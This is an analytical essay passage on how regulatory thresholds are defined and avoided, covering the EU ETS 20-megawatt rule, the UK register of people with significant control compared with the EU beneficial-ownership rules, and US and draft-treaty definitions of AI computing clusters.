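A gas plant of 20.5 megawatts that runs for 4,000 full-load hours a year emits about 16,600 tonnes of CO2. At an allowance price of €75 a tonne, those emissions would cost over €1.2 million, and the operator could avoid the whole amount by removing half a megawatt of capacity. Free allowances reduce the incentive to do this, and for some factories may reverse it.

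There is little direct evidence that companies respond to the 20-megawatt threshold. The Apollo Tyres case shows that at least one company limited its boilers to stay below it. The CJEU saw nothing artificial in Granarolo's sale. Even if it had, two court cases couldn't show how common avoidance is.

Bogachev and Venmans come closest to answering the question, although they were studying how much the ETS reduced emissions. They matched 1,101 ETS installations in France, the UK, the Netherlands and Norway with 1,806 installations outside the system that had similar emissions, and estimated that the ETS cut emissions by 14 to 22 percent on average between 2008 and 2023. Their comparison assumes that companies couldn't choose which side of the threshold to be on, because an installation's size is hard to change.

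They did not test whether plants cluster just below 20 megawatts. Their assumption is plausible for plants that existed before the ETS began in 2005, but weaker for boilers that companies have replaced since. They also excluded companies with plants both inside and outside the system, because such companies might have moved production between the two. This suited their purpose but removed some of the companies most likely to have split a plant.

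There is better evidence on a different ETS threshold. From 2013, a plant whose output fell too far below its past level lost part of its free allowances for the following year. If output fell to half the past level, for example, the plant lost half of them. *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2014) estimates how this rule affected production, using data on 246 plants that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement.

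Suppose a plant once made a million tonnes of clinker a year and is entitled to 700,000 free allowances. If weak demand reduces its output to 450,000 tonnes, it receives only 350,000. It can get the other 350,000 back by making just over 50,000 extra tonnes, and it needs only about 43,000 of those allowances to cover the extra emissions. Plants responded to this incentive, and the published version of the study, *EU ETS free allocations and activity level thresholds*, estimates that the thresholds led to 6.4 million tonnes of excess clinker in 2012, or 5 percent of EU output.

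This shows that industrial companies will change what they do to get on the better side of an ETS threshold when the change is cheap. Running a kiln for a few more weeks is much easier than rebuilding a boiler house, so the result doesn't show how many companies would rebuild. It does suggest looking at times when capacity is cheap to change, such as when a company orders a new boiler or can limit an old one with software.

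ETS data alone can't show whether operators stay below the threshold on purpose, because a plant kept at 19 megawatts usually has no entry. But a separate EU law on air pollution requires countries to keep registers of combustion plants between 1 and 50 megawatts, including their rated input. A researcher could group these plants into installations and count the installations at each size. An excess at 18 to 20 megawatts and a shortage just above would suggest avoidance, especially if the pattern were absent among plants built before 2005. Without that comparison, the researcher couldn't rule out that the excess only reflects standard boiler sizes.

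## Control of a company: the 25 percent test for people with significant control

The UK register of people with significant control (PSCs) adds up shares and votes, as the EU ETS adds up megawatts. Control also helps to set the boundary of a US greenhouse gas facility, but companies largely have to work out for themselves what it means. In the UK, Schedule 1A of the *Companies Act 2006* has defined control at length since April 2016.

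### The five tests

An individual has significant control over a company if they meet at least one of these tests:

| Test | What the person must have |
|---|---|
| Shares | More than 25 percent of the shares, directly or indirectly |
| Votes | More than 25 percent of the voting rights, directly or indirectly |
| Board | The right to appoint or remove directors who hold a majority of the board's votes |
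| Influence | The right to exercise significant influence or control over the company, or the actual exercise of it |
| Trust or firm | Significant influence or control over a trust, or over a partnership that is not a legal person, whose trustees or members meet one of the other tests |

The share test uses nominal value, the face value that a company gives a share, and ignores what the share is worth. Suppose a company has issued 900 shares of £1 and 10,000 shares of one penny, each with one vote. The founder holds all the penny shares and an investor holds the rest. By nominal value, the founder has 10 percent of the shares (£100 of £1,000) but 92 percent of the votes. The investor has 90 percent of the shares and 8 percent of the votes. The company must name both of them, but someone who reads only the shareholdings will wrongly conclude that the investor runs it.

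Anyone with more than half the votes can usually remove directors, as the law firm Gateley explains in *The PSC regime is no longer new*, so they normally meet the board test too. But a company doesn't have to report influence for anyone who already meets the share, vote or board test, according to the official guidance for companies, *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025). A founder with a 30 percent stake who gives the board its orders can therefore have the same entry as a retired investor with 30 percent who never votes.

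Control can also change without anyone buying or selling shares. If an investor gains voting rights only when the company misses a loan payment, those rights don't count until it does. From that day, the investor may belong on the register.

### Whose shares count together

If four people each own exactly 25 percent of a company, none of them is registered on the basis of their shares, because the Act requires more than 25 percent. A company with three equal owners has to name all three. At most three people can pass the share test on their own holdings, since four stakes above 25 percent would total more than 100 percent.

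If two holders have a joint arrangement, the aggregation rule treats each of them as holding both stakes. A joint arrangement is a settled plan to use all or nearly all of their rights together.

| Four owners with 25 percent each | People named | Sum of their recorded stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 0 | 0% |
| Two of them always vote together | 2 | 100% |
| All four always vote together | 4 | 400% |

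In the second row, the two people own half the company between them, but each counts as holding 50 percent. This overlap is deliberate and suits a register whose purpose is to name people, but adding up the percentages would overstate how much of the company they own.

A custom or an understanding counts as an arrangement if it has some stability, even without a contract. A one-off agreement to vote together doesn't count. When two people jointly own a block of shares, each counts as holding the whole block.

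The law treats shares held by a nominee as belonging to the person the nominee holds them for. If six nominees each hold 15 percent for the same person, the law treats that person as holding 90 percent and the nominees as holding nothing. The same applies to votes that one person holds but another controls.

On paper this is a strong rule against splitting a stake, but it depends on private facts. The company's list of shareholders would show six people with 15 percent each and nothing to connect them. Under the guidance, companies should look for signs such as relatives who vote the same way, and send a formal notice to anyone they suspect of being a nominee. Ignoring such a notice without a reasonable excuse is a crime, but the company has to suspect a nominee before it sends one.

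### When a company appears in place of a person

Only an individual can be a PSC, with a few exceptions such as governments, but many companies belong to other companies. A company must name another company as its controller if the other company meets one of the five tests and either reports its own PSCs in the UK or has voting shares on one of certain stock markets. The law calls such a controller a relevant legal entity, and a company normally names only the first one in each chain of ownership. If Company A belongs to Company B, B belongs to C, and C belongs to Mary, then A names B, B names C, and C names Mary, so anyone who wants to know who owns A has to open three records.

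This avoids repeating Mary's details in every company she owns. But a chain leads to a person only if the last company has someone to name. If four unrelated people each owned a quarter of C, the records for A and B would each name a company, and C would report that it had no PSC. A chain can also end at a listed company, which is exempt because stock market rules require separate disclosures, starting at 3 percent of the votes in the UK. Using data from March 2018, the campaign group Global Witness found 328 companies in circular structures, where they appeared to control themselves.

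Direct and indirect holdings can overlap too. In one of the guidance's examples, a person holds 20 percent of a company directly and the other 80 percent through a second UK company. The first company must enter both the second company and the person, and must give the person's stake as the total of the two holdings. The entries therefore represent stakes of 80 and 100 percent, which add up to 180 percent because the indirect holding is counted twice.

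An unlisted foreign company can't appear on the register as a relevant legal entity. The UK company below it has to look for someone with a majority stake in the foreign company, and keep going up the chain until it finds an individual or a company that qualifies. Under the law, someone has a majority stake if they meet any of four conditions: they hold a majority of the votes, they are a member with the right to appoint or remove most of the board, they are a member who controls most of the votes by agreement with others, or they have dominant influence.

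Whether an owner is disclosed can therefore depend on where a holding company is registered. Suppose two unrelated partners each own half of a holding company, which owns all of a UK business. If the holding company is English, the business records the holding company, which in turn records both partners. If the holding company is foreign and unlisted, the business records a partner who has a majority stake in it, but neither partner has a majority of its votes. Unless one of them has another kind of majority stake or meets the influence test, the business reports that it has no PSC.

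Some companies in this position name the foreign company. Global Witness found more than 10,000 that had named a foreign company that was unlikely to qualify, and 72 percent of those had links to a secrecy jurisdiction. These are filing errors, but a correct filing might not have named anyone either.

### Majority stakes and multiplication

The UK's majority-stake rule is all or nothing. Let h be a person's share of the votes in a holding company, and s the holding company's share of the target company. If the person has no other kind of majority stake:

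UK indirect holding = s if h is more than 50%, and zero otherwise

The alternative is to multiply along the chain:

Multiplied holding = h × s

Either method can give the higher figure. Someone with 60 percent of a holding company that owns 30 percent of the target has 30 percent under the UK rule but only 18 percent by multiplication. Someone with 50 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the target has nothing under the UK rule but 30 percent by multiplication. The UK rule measures voting power, since whoever controls the holding company can cast all of its votes in the target. Multiplication comes closer to measuring a person's financial share.

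The EU has chosen to calculate ownership by multiplication, but not as the only test. Regulation 2024/1624, part of a package of anti-money-laundering laws, sets a single definition of a beneficial owner for all member states from July 2027. Springlex's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024) reproduces the rule that, to qualify through ownership, a person needs a stake of 25 percent or more, calculated by multiplying the holdings along each ownership chain and adding the results, unless Article 54 applies.

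Article 54 covers chains that combine ownership at one layer with control at another. An ownership interest there means at least 25 percent, and control through ownership means 50 percent plus one share or vote. A person is a beneficial owner if they control a company that has an ownership interest in the target, or if they have an ownership interest in a company that controls the target. The person whose stake is 18 percent by multiplication therefore counts in the EU as well, because they control a company that owns 30 percent of the target.

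| Person's stakes | UK total | By multiplication | Who counts the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of a company that owns 30% of the target | 30% | 18% | UK, and EU through Article 54 |
| 50% of a company that owns 60% | 0% | 30% | EU |
| 30% of a company that owns 60% | 0% | 18% | EU, through Article 54 |
| 40% of one company that owns 40%, and 30% of another that owns 40% | 0% | 28% | EU |
| 10% directly, and 60% of a company that owns 20% | 30% | 22% | UK |

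The table assumes that the person has no other means of control. The EU rule is broader in most of these cases, but the last row appears to be an exception. The UK adds the holding company's full 20 percent to the person's own 10, for a total of 30 percent. The EU counts only the person's share of that 20 percent, for a total of 22 percent, and Article 54 doesn't seem to apply because the holding company's own stake is below 25 percent.

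In the three rows where only the EU counts the person, the person would still appear in the UK register if the holding companies were British, because those companies' own records would list them. But a reader could not calculate the person's total share of the target, because UK records give stakes in broad bands. In the fourth row, all four stakes would appear as "more than 25% but not more than 50%", so the reader could conclude only that the total was between 12.5 and 50 percent.

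Whether a holding of exactly 25 percent counts also affects who is registered. If four people own equal shares of a company, none of them has to be registered for their shareholding in the UK, where the test is more than 25 percent, but all four do in the EU, where it is 25 percent or more.

The new rule will also change some national registers without any change in ownership. According to Deloitte Legal, German practice requires more than 50 percent at each level of the chain and doesn't permit multiplying the percentages. An article on JD Supra calls the new method a significant change. When it takes effect, companies may have to name people who have held the same stakes for years.

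### An analysis of 6.1 million entities

The fullest recent study of the UK register is *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* by Jofre and Knobel (2025). Jofre works at Open Ownership, which promotes registers of beneficial owners, and Knobel at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. They used a copy of the register from June 7, 2024 that Open Ownership had converted to a standard format. They removed inactive entities and ended relationships, and matched people and entities to unique identifiers. They then described the register as a whole and looked for unusual patterns.

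The copy covered about 5.2 million individual owners and 6.1 million entities, mostly companies. Of the entities, 1,201,176, or 20 percent, had no individual owner on record. Of those, 86,468 named only other entities as owners, and 1,114,708 had no ownership record.

They also found one entity with 41 individual owners, each declaring 25 to 50 percent of the votes and the right to appoint the board. Those votes would add up to more than 1,000 percent, and Jofre and Knobel call the entry clearly inaccurate. They may be right, but a total above 100 percent doesn't prove an error. If the 41 people had a joint arrangement covering 30 percent of the votes, the law would treat each of them as holding 30 percent, and the company would have to register them all that way. Their board rights would need a separate basis, such as a clause in the company's constitution, because people with less than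 half the votes can't normally remove directors. Jofre and Knobel recommend automatic checks for implausible entries. A check that prompts Companies House to ask about an arrangement would be useful, but one that rejects every total above 100 percent would block some correct filings.

Overlap between the tests causes more widespread problems. The data show about a million people with shares in a single entity but no votes, and 55 percent of them hold at least three-quarters of the shares. More than half a million people are unlikely to own that much of a company in which they can't vote, so many of these companies probably reported the shares and left out the votes.

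The board test shows a similar pattern. Of the 3.1 million people with several kinds of interest in one entity, 28 percent reported shares and votes but no board rights. Jofre and Knobel found that 57 percent of people who reported both shares and votes were in the highest band for each. If that proportion holds for the 28 percent, about half a million people had at least three-quarters of the votes but no recorded power over the board. By Gateley's reasoning, most of them should have that power, but a researcher who counted only recorded board rights would miss them.

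### Why a missing owner can be lawful

Not all of the 1,114,708 entities without an ownership record are breaking the law. Jofre and Knobel give three possible explanations: the entity failed to comply, someone made a data entry error, or no individual met any of the tests. Their figures can't show how many entities fall under each explanation.

Under the guidance, a company's entry should never be empty. A company that has taken reasonable steps and found no PSC must say so, and one that is still looking must say that instead. Companies House can therefore distinguish a company that has filed a statement from one that has filed nothing. It can't tell from the statement whether the company really has no PSC. All of the companies below could file the same one:

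| Who really owns the company | Is the statement correct? |
|---|---|
| Five unrelated people with 20 percent each | Yes |
| A foreign holding company with two unrelated half-owners, neither of whom has other control | Yes |
| One person behind five nominees, unknown to the company | No |
| One person with all the shares, known to the company | No |

The shareholder list might expose the last company but not the one with nominees, whose list would look just like that of the five unrelated owners. Checking even the easier cases is slow because the UK keeps shareholder data in unstructured form, separate from the PSC register.

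The register has had this problem since it began. Global Witness and volunteer data scientists analysed the March 2018 data and found that 87 percent of companies, almost 3.6 million, had named at least one controlling person or company. More than 335,000 had declared none. Companies House put non-compliance at about 1.5 percent, but it mainly counted companies that had submitted nothing, and it treated a company that falsely declared it had no PSC as compliant. Global Witness thought the true rate was probably far higher, but could not give an exact figure.

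The rise from 13 percent without an entry in 2018 to 18 percent without an ownership record in 2024 may not be real, because the two studies selected and cleaned their data differently. If it is real, it could mean that more companies have many small owners, are hiding their owners, or are late with their paperwork.

The EU regulation requires more of companies in this position. A company that can't identify a beneficial owner must explain why and give the details of its senior managers. Naming the managers doesn't make them beneficial owners, but it gives investigators someone to question. The explanation may be more useful, because an official can check "we have five shareholders with 20 percent each" against the shareholder list but can't do the same with "we have no PSC". Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026)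 cites Latvia as a good example because its company register shows the full chain of ownership.

The UK has tightened its checks without changing the definition of significant control. Since November 18, 2025, Companies House has held the only PSC register for each company, and individual PSCs have had to verify their identities. Verification should make it harder to invent an owner, but it does nothing about companies that name no one, and it does not yet apply to companies listed on the register in place of people.

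### What the percentage bands hide

UK companies report shares and votes in three bands, which start at 25, 50 and 75 percent. The lowest band includes exactly 50 percent, so a person with 26 percent looks the same as a person with half. Jofre and Knobel found about 352,000 entities in which two owners with the same types of interest both reported a shareholding in this band. They interpret most of these as equal partnerships, which is plausible, but two people with 26 percent each would produce the same entries, and the other 48 percent could belong to people the register doesn't name.

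The bands also make it impossible to see whether people keep their stakes just below the threshold, as some companies may keep boilers just below 20 megawatts. The register does not list a person for holding 24 percent of the shares, and it records a person with 26 percent only in a band that runs up to 50 percent.

If the register gave exact percentages, a researcher could look for a shortage of stakes just above 25 percent, but would still need the shareholder lists to find an excess just below it. Stakes of exactly 25 percent would be poor evidence of avoidance, because four founders who divide a company equally will each have one. A surplus at 24.9 percent would be stronger evidence, especially if it appeared only after the register began in 2016.

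### The case for a lower threshold

Schedule 1A allows the UK government to raise or lower the 25 percent threshold by regulation, without a new act, if Parliament approves. A lower threshold would require companies to name more people and make it harder to split a company into stakes that nobody has to report.

| The test is more than | Most people who can pass on their own shares | Equal owners needed for no entry by shareholding |
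|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 4 |
| 15% | 6 | 7 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 5% | 19 | 20 |

The last column also shows how many nominees someone would need to make a wholly owned company look as if it had no large shareholder. Finding 20 people willing to hold shares in secret is harder than finding four, and each extra person might reveal the arrangement. But a professional nominee service could supply 20 names, so a lower threshold would probably work better against owners who recruit their own nominees than against those who pay for a service.

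The Tax Justice Network wants no threshold. Anyone with a single share, vote or benefit would have to appear in the register, as they do in Argentina. Critics object that this would cost more, because registries and banks would have more people to identify and verify. The network replies, in Jofre and Knobel's summary, that companies already have to do most of the work. If Mary owns 40 percent of a company, the company has to trace the other 60 percent to be sure that nobody else holds more than 25 percent and that Mary doesn't own more of it through another route.

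That is a good argument for Mary's company, but it is weaker for the most common kind of company. If one person holds 80 percent of the shares and votes, nobody else can hold more than 25 percent, and tracing the remaining 20 percent wouldn't move the main owner into a higher band. Unless the company has reason to suspect a joint arrangement or other influence, it can reasonably stop tracing owners there. With no threshold, it would have to identify everyone behind the remaining 20 percent.

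The network also expected most UK companies to have only one or a few owners, in which case a lower threshold would add little work. Of the 2.6 million entities linked to a person with several kinds of interest, 80 percent had only one individual owner on record, and Global Witness counted an average of 1.13 PSCs per company in 2018. These figures seem to support the network's expectation, but both come from a register that leaves out most people with 25 percent or less, so they can't show how many smaller owners there are. Shareholder lists could give a better estimate, at least for direct holdings.

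Open Ownership favors setting the threshold according to risk and a country's aims, and doesn't recommend a particular figure. It warns that a very low threshold may add costs without adding much useful information. Similarly, the European Commission must assess by July 10, 2029 whether to lower the EU's threshold for kinds of companies that carry a higher risk of money laundering. The lower figure would normally be at most 15 percent. At 15 percent, a company whose owners hold equal shares would have to name them only if there were six or fewer.

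### The case for 25 percent

Apart from cost, the main argument for keeping 25 percent is that other countries use it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommends 25 percent as a maximum and encourages countries to adjust it to their risks. A shared figure is easier for a bank with customers in several countries. But a country that chose 10 percent would still meet the standard. A shared figure also doesn't make registers match, as the four equal owners and the different rules on indirect stakes show.

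Defenders of the threshold can also point to the influence test, which applies whatever the size of a person's stake. How much this helps depends on what counts as influence. *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026), which the UK government published in March 2026, sets out the current explanation. It replaced the 2017 version, which the law firm HSF Kramer described when the new text was still a draft.

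Under the 2026 guidance, a person who can direct a company's activities has control, and a person who can ensure that it generally does what they want has significant influence. Examples include a founder who has sold most of their shares but whose voting advice the majority shareholders almost always follow, and an outsider who regularly directs a large part of the board. Directors, lawyers, lenders, suppliers and customers do not qualify through those roles alone. They may qualify if they also have an unusual power, such as a director who owns a patent that the business depends on and uses it to get their way.

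A person who can block a company's borrowing without consulting anyone may have significant influence. But a veto that exists to protect a minority shareholder and applies only to borrowing above an agreed limit probably isn't enough on its own. Two investors with similar vetoes could therefore be classified differently because of the size of the limit or the reason for the clause. The EU regulation seems likely to cover more of these investors, since it treats "relevant veto rights" attached to shares as a means of control, though companies will still have to decide which vetoes are relevant.

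The Tax Justice Network objects that outsiders often can't assess influence without a company's internal documents. On this view, a lower percentage threshold would expose some people whom the influence test covers only in theory. Jofre and Knobel's figures lend some support to this, since only about 4 percent of the interests in the register were "other influence or control", while shares and votes made up 73 percent.

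A low number of influence entries could also mean that few people control companies without owning much of them. The category may also include people who only manage a company, as well as missing some who control one. About 280,000 people reported influence over a single entity in which they held no shares or votes, and Jofre and Knobel suggest that some may be senior managers, who don't have to register merely because of their jobs.

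Lowering the ownership threshold and testing for influence are not really substitutes, because they identify different people. A person with 12 percent of the shares and no say in the company would appear under a 10 percent threshold, but the influence test would rightly exclude them. Someone who owns no shares but controls the company through family pressure would escape any ownership threshold. The EU regulation requires companies to apply the ownership and control tests in parallel, so a company that finds a large shareholder must still check whether anyone else controls it.

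### Control and financial benefit

The UK register mainly records who has power over a company, and it often doesn't show who receives the money. The influence test explicitly includes people who aren't seeking any financial gain.

Suppose a company has 100 shares of £1. A founder holds 90 voting shares, and an investor holds 10 shares that carry no votes but entitle her to 80 percent of the profits. She has only 10 percent of the shares by nominal value and no votes, so she fails both the share test and the vote test. If she has no other influence, she doesn't appear on the UK register. Under the EU regulation she is a beneficial owner, because a right to 25 percent or more of the profits is an ownership interest.

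UK law does count profit rights in companies without share capital, where holding "more than 25 percent of the shares" means holding a right to more than 25 percent of the capital or profits. An investor with the same 80 percent of the profits would therefore have to appear on the register if the company had no share capital, so whether the same financial interest is registered depends on the company's legal form.

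Many investment funds are limited partnerships, in which general partners run the fund and limited partners supply most of the money. An individual doesn't meet the share, vote or board test merely by being a limited partner. If a pension investor supplies 90 percent of the money in a fund that owns a whole company, the company would ordinarily report the general partner and not the investor.

Jofre and Knobel argue that ownership should include the right to use, enjoy and benefit from a company or its assets. This definition is better for tracing bribes or untaxed profits, because a corrupt official may care more about dividends than votes. But it would be a poor way to identify who is responsible for what a company does. The investor who receives 80 percent of the profits can't appoint a director or stop a contract; the founder makes those decisions.

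A register could show both who controls a company and who profits from it if it recorded votes, profit rights and board powers separately, with exact figures for each. The UK register has separate entries for shares, votes and board rights, but for an ordinary company it has none for profits. Its users often treat the shareholding as a substitute, which works when every share carries the same rights but not when a company gives profits and control to different people.

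## Defining a computing cluster

The US government has twice written a definition of a computing cluster for mandatory reporting, and neither is in force. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster report its location and computing power. The order let Commerce define the term. Until it did, the order covered any set of machines in a single data center that were linked by data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second and had a combined theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations (additions or multiplications) per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023).

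The links can be indirect, because the order refers to machines that are "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. The boundary rule therefore sorts the machines in a data center into groups with no fast link between one group and another. If r is a machine's maximum number of operations per second:

Cluster capacity C = the sum of r over all machines in the group

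A group is large enough to report if C is at least 10^20. Each machine belongs to exactly one group, so no machine can count toward two groups.

Commerce proposed its own definition in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It keeps the 10^20 threshold, raises the required link speed to more than 300 gigabits per second and drops the requirement of a single data center. It also specifies that the capacity is "without sparsity" (a technique that lets chips skip some multiplications by zero) and that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Raising the link speed can only split groups and dropping the location requirement can only merge them, so the two changes push the registry's total in opposite directions.

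The location condition may not have been removed entirely, because the proposed regulation still refers to "data center networking", although Commerce's introduction to it mentions only "networking". A company with two campuses could argue that the cable between them is long-distance networking rather than data center networking, so the campuses are separate clusters.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Another order that month told officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2025). Commerce has not finalized its proposal, which AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists as proposed but not enacted (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The department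 had already run one mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024. Both the survey and the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which is still law, so a later administration could probably revive the proposal.

### How many chips make 10^20

The threshold is set in operations per second, so a company has to calculate how many its chips can perform before it knows whether to file. The usual reference chip is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Its speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply.

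In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues put the H100's speed at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. They also calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. This implies that each chip's maximum 8-bit speed is about 1,980 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed.

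Dividing 10^20 operations per second by the speed of one chip gives the number of chips needed to reach that total. Sparsity can double a chip's nominal speed, and counting each multiply-and-add as one operation would halve it.

| How the company counts | Trillion operations per second per H100 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, multiply-and-add as one operation | 495 | 202,000 |
| 16-bit, multiply-and-add as two | 989 | 101,000 |
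| 8-bit, multiply-and-add as two | 1,980 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,960 | 25,300 |

The 2023 order doesn't exclude any of these methods, although few companies would use the one in the top row because the industry convention is to count two operations. The 2024 proposal rules out the top and bottom rows but allows the middle two. The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" doesn't narrow the choice, since it specifies the kinds of number but not their length. The words "for AI training" would exclude 8-bit operations if developers trained only with 16-bit numbers, but Scher and colleagues treat 8-bit training as realistic.

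Suppose two companies each have a cluster of 60,000 H100s. One counts 16-bit operations, calculates a capacity of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second and doesn't file, while the other counts 8-bit operations, calculates 1.19 × 10^20 and files. With 120,000 H100s each, both would file, but one would report twice the capacity of the other. Both companies would be telling the truth, and an inspector who counted the chips would find no mistake.

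Newer chips can widen the gap. If a chip performed 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations or 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations, a cluster would need 40,000, 20,000 or 10,000 of them, respectively, to reach 10^20 operations per second. Whether the 4-bit figure counts might depend on whether anyone can train a model with 4-bit numbers. If researchers worked out how, clusters could cross the threshold without any new hardware.

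A registry can avoid most of this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number length in bits. Scher and colleagues use such a measure, called total processing performance. For an H100 it is about 15,800 in either format (989 × 16 or 1,980 × 8), and for the hypothetical chip it is 40,000 in all three formats. The registry would still need a rule for chips whose speed more than doubles when the number length halves, as might happen with a chip designed mainly for very short numbers. It could use each chip's highest result.

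Measuring electricity instead would avoid the problem of number formats. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a July 2025 order, defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. If an H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, 100 megawatts supports about 71,000 H100s, which is between the counts from the two readings of the 2024 proposal. Power is easy to meter, but 100 megawatts supports more computing every year as chips become more efficient, and a test of new load excludes capacity that operators built earlier.

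### A threshold of sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. Their draft treaty would require governments to put every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility under international monitoring. A cluster is covered if its capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s, a threshold about 6,300 times lower than 10^20 operations per second.

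The threshold of 16 H100s was chosen to fit the treaty's limits on training. The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and prohibit those above 10^24. On the assumptions in the 7.3-day example, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen of the chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to own that many.

The draft counts chips together if they meet any one of three conditions: they are physically co-located, the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or someone has networked them to perform workloads together. Each alternative adds chips to the group, whereas the US texts required several conditions at once, which makes groups smaller.

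A low threshold makes the boundary matter less for large clusters. Even if a company splits 120,000 chips into a hundred parts, each part is still far above 16 H100s. The boundary problems affect small owners instead. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the threshold and don't count, but a third in the same building would bring all 24 chips into the system. The draft also has no ownership condition, so if two unrelated tenants each kept ten H100s in one building, they might together have a covered cluster without either knowing.

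The draft would also bar governments from breaking up clusters to escape the definition and from moving unmonitored chips between sites to defeat monitoring. Like the EU's ban on abuse of law, the rule against breaking up clusters depends on why someone arranged the equipment as they did, which is hard to prove. It may be more useful that the draft would require each government to update a register every 90 days with the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. With that list, an inspector could regroup the chips under a different boundary rule and see whether the result changed.

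### Slow links, partitions and growing clusters

A link-speed threshold is easier to check than the EU's "technical connection" test, but it can still split one working system in two. Suppose a data center has two halls with 60,000 H100s each and a 200-gigabit link between them. Each hall has a capacity of 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The 2023 order would treat the halls as one cluster with a capacity of 1.19 × 10^20, which is large enough to report. The 2024 proposal would treat them as two clusters because the link is too slow, and neither would be large enough to report.

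Ten such cables might connect the halls, with a combined speed of 2,000 gigabits per second. Neither US text specifies whether the limit applies to one cable, one machine or the whole bundle, a gap like the one over burners and kilns in the EU ETS. Scher and colleagues close it by adding up the bandwidth between all separate machines.

Cloud companies also use software to divide a physical network, so that customers can't reach each other's machines. The words "theoretical maximum" in the US texts suggest that a cluster's boundaries are those of the physical network. If software partitions counted as boundaries, a company could change a setting to split a cluster of 120,000 H100s into two that it wouldn't have to report, then reverse the change for a training run. The test the EU's highest court set for Apollo Tyres' boilers would work here too. A software limit should count only if it is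 permanent and the authority can verify it.

Companies often build a cluster in stages. Suppose one installs 40,000 H100s each year on a single network. The cluster's 16-bit capacity is 4.0 × 10^19 after the first year, 7.9 × 10^19 after the second and 1.19 × 10^20 after the third. Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce would have had no record of the first two stages. It would normally have learned of the third between three and six months ahead, because the company would have had to give notice each quarter of anything reportable it planned for the next six months.

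It is less clear whether a company must keep reporting a cluster after that. The 2023 order covered anyone who possesses a large cluster, but the proposed regulation applies to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. A company that finished its cluster could affirm in each of seven quarters that it had no new activity and then stop filing, even though the cluster was still running. Commerce's introduction, however, suggests that companies would have to keep filing for as long as they met the requirements. Under the narrower reading, the registry would list only recently acquired or built clusters, and adding up its current entries would understate how much computing power existed.

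Mixed chips make the sum itself ambiguous. Suppose a network has 40,000 H100s and 10,000 of the hypothetical newer chips.

| Formats used | Capacity of the H100s | Capacity of the newer chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit for both | 4.0 × 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 6.5 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit for both | 7.9 × 10^19 | 5.0 × 10^19 | 1.29 × 10^20 |
| Each chip's fastest | 7.9 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1.79 × 10^20 |

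The last row adds 8-bit operations to 4-bit ones, which is poor arithmetic but a natural reading of "theoretical maximum".

The definition also has to settle whether to include hardware used mainly for inference, which means running finished models. Many chips can do both jobs, and "for AI training" could refer to what a cluster is able to do or to what its operator uses it for. If use decided, a company could leave 120,000 H100s out of the registry while using them to answer customers' questions, and start a training run on them the next day. Training and inference also overlap, because in reinforcement learning a model produces large numbers of answers as part of its own training. Scher and colleagues go by capability and count any chips that someone could configure to train or run AI. That makes the list longer, but operators can't change whether their chips count by changing what they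 run on them.

### One training run on several campuses

The single data center condition assumes that machines need to be close together to train a large model. This was largely true when companies relied on very fast links between all their chips. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, although the distances between the sites aren't public. One reason to split training across sites is that it can be easier to find power for several medium-sized sites than for one very large one.

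The usual method keeps a full copy of the model at each site. Each copy trains on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. How fast the link must be depends on how often they do this:

Average link speed = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ seconds between exchanges

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Suppose a model has a trillion of them at 16 bits each, and each training step takes 10 seconds.

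| How often the sites exchange changes | Average speed needed (gigabits per second) | Limits it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,600 | 25, 100 and 300 |
| Every 24 steps | 67 | 25 |
| Every 38 minutes | 7 | None |

Researchers have used the two longer intervals with much smaller models. According to Kryś and colleagues, the startup Prime Intellect exchanged changes every 38 minutes when it trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet. At Google, Douillard, Rush and colleagues used the 24-step interval in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They divided the model into 24 fragments, and at each step every group of chips exchanged one fragment with a central program. The program combined the changes from whichever groups were ready, so one slow or broken group didn't hold up the rest.

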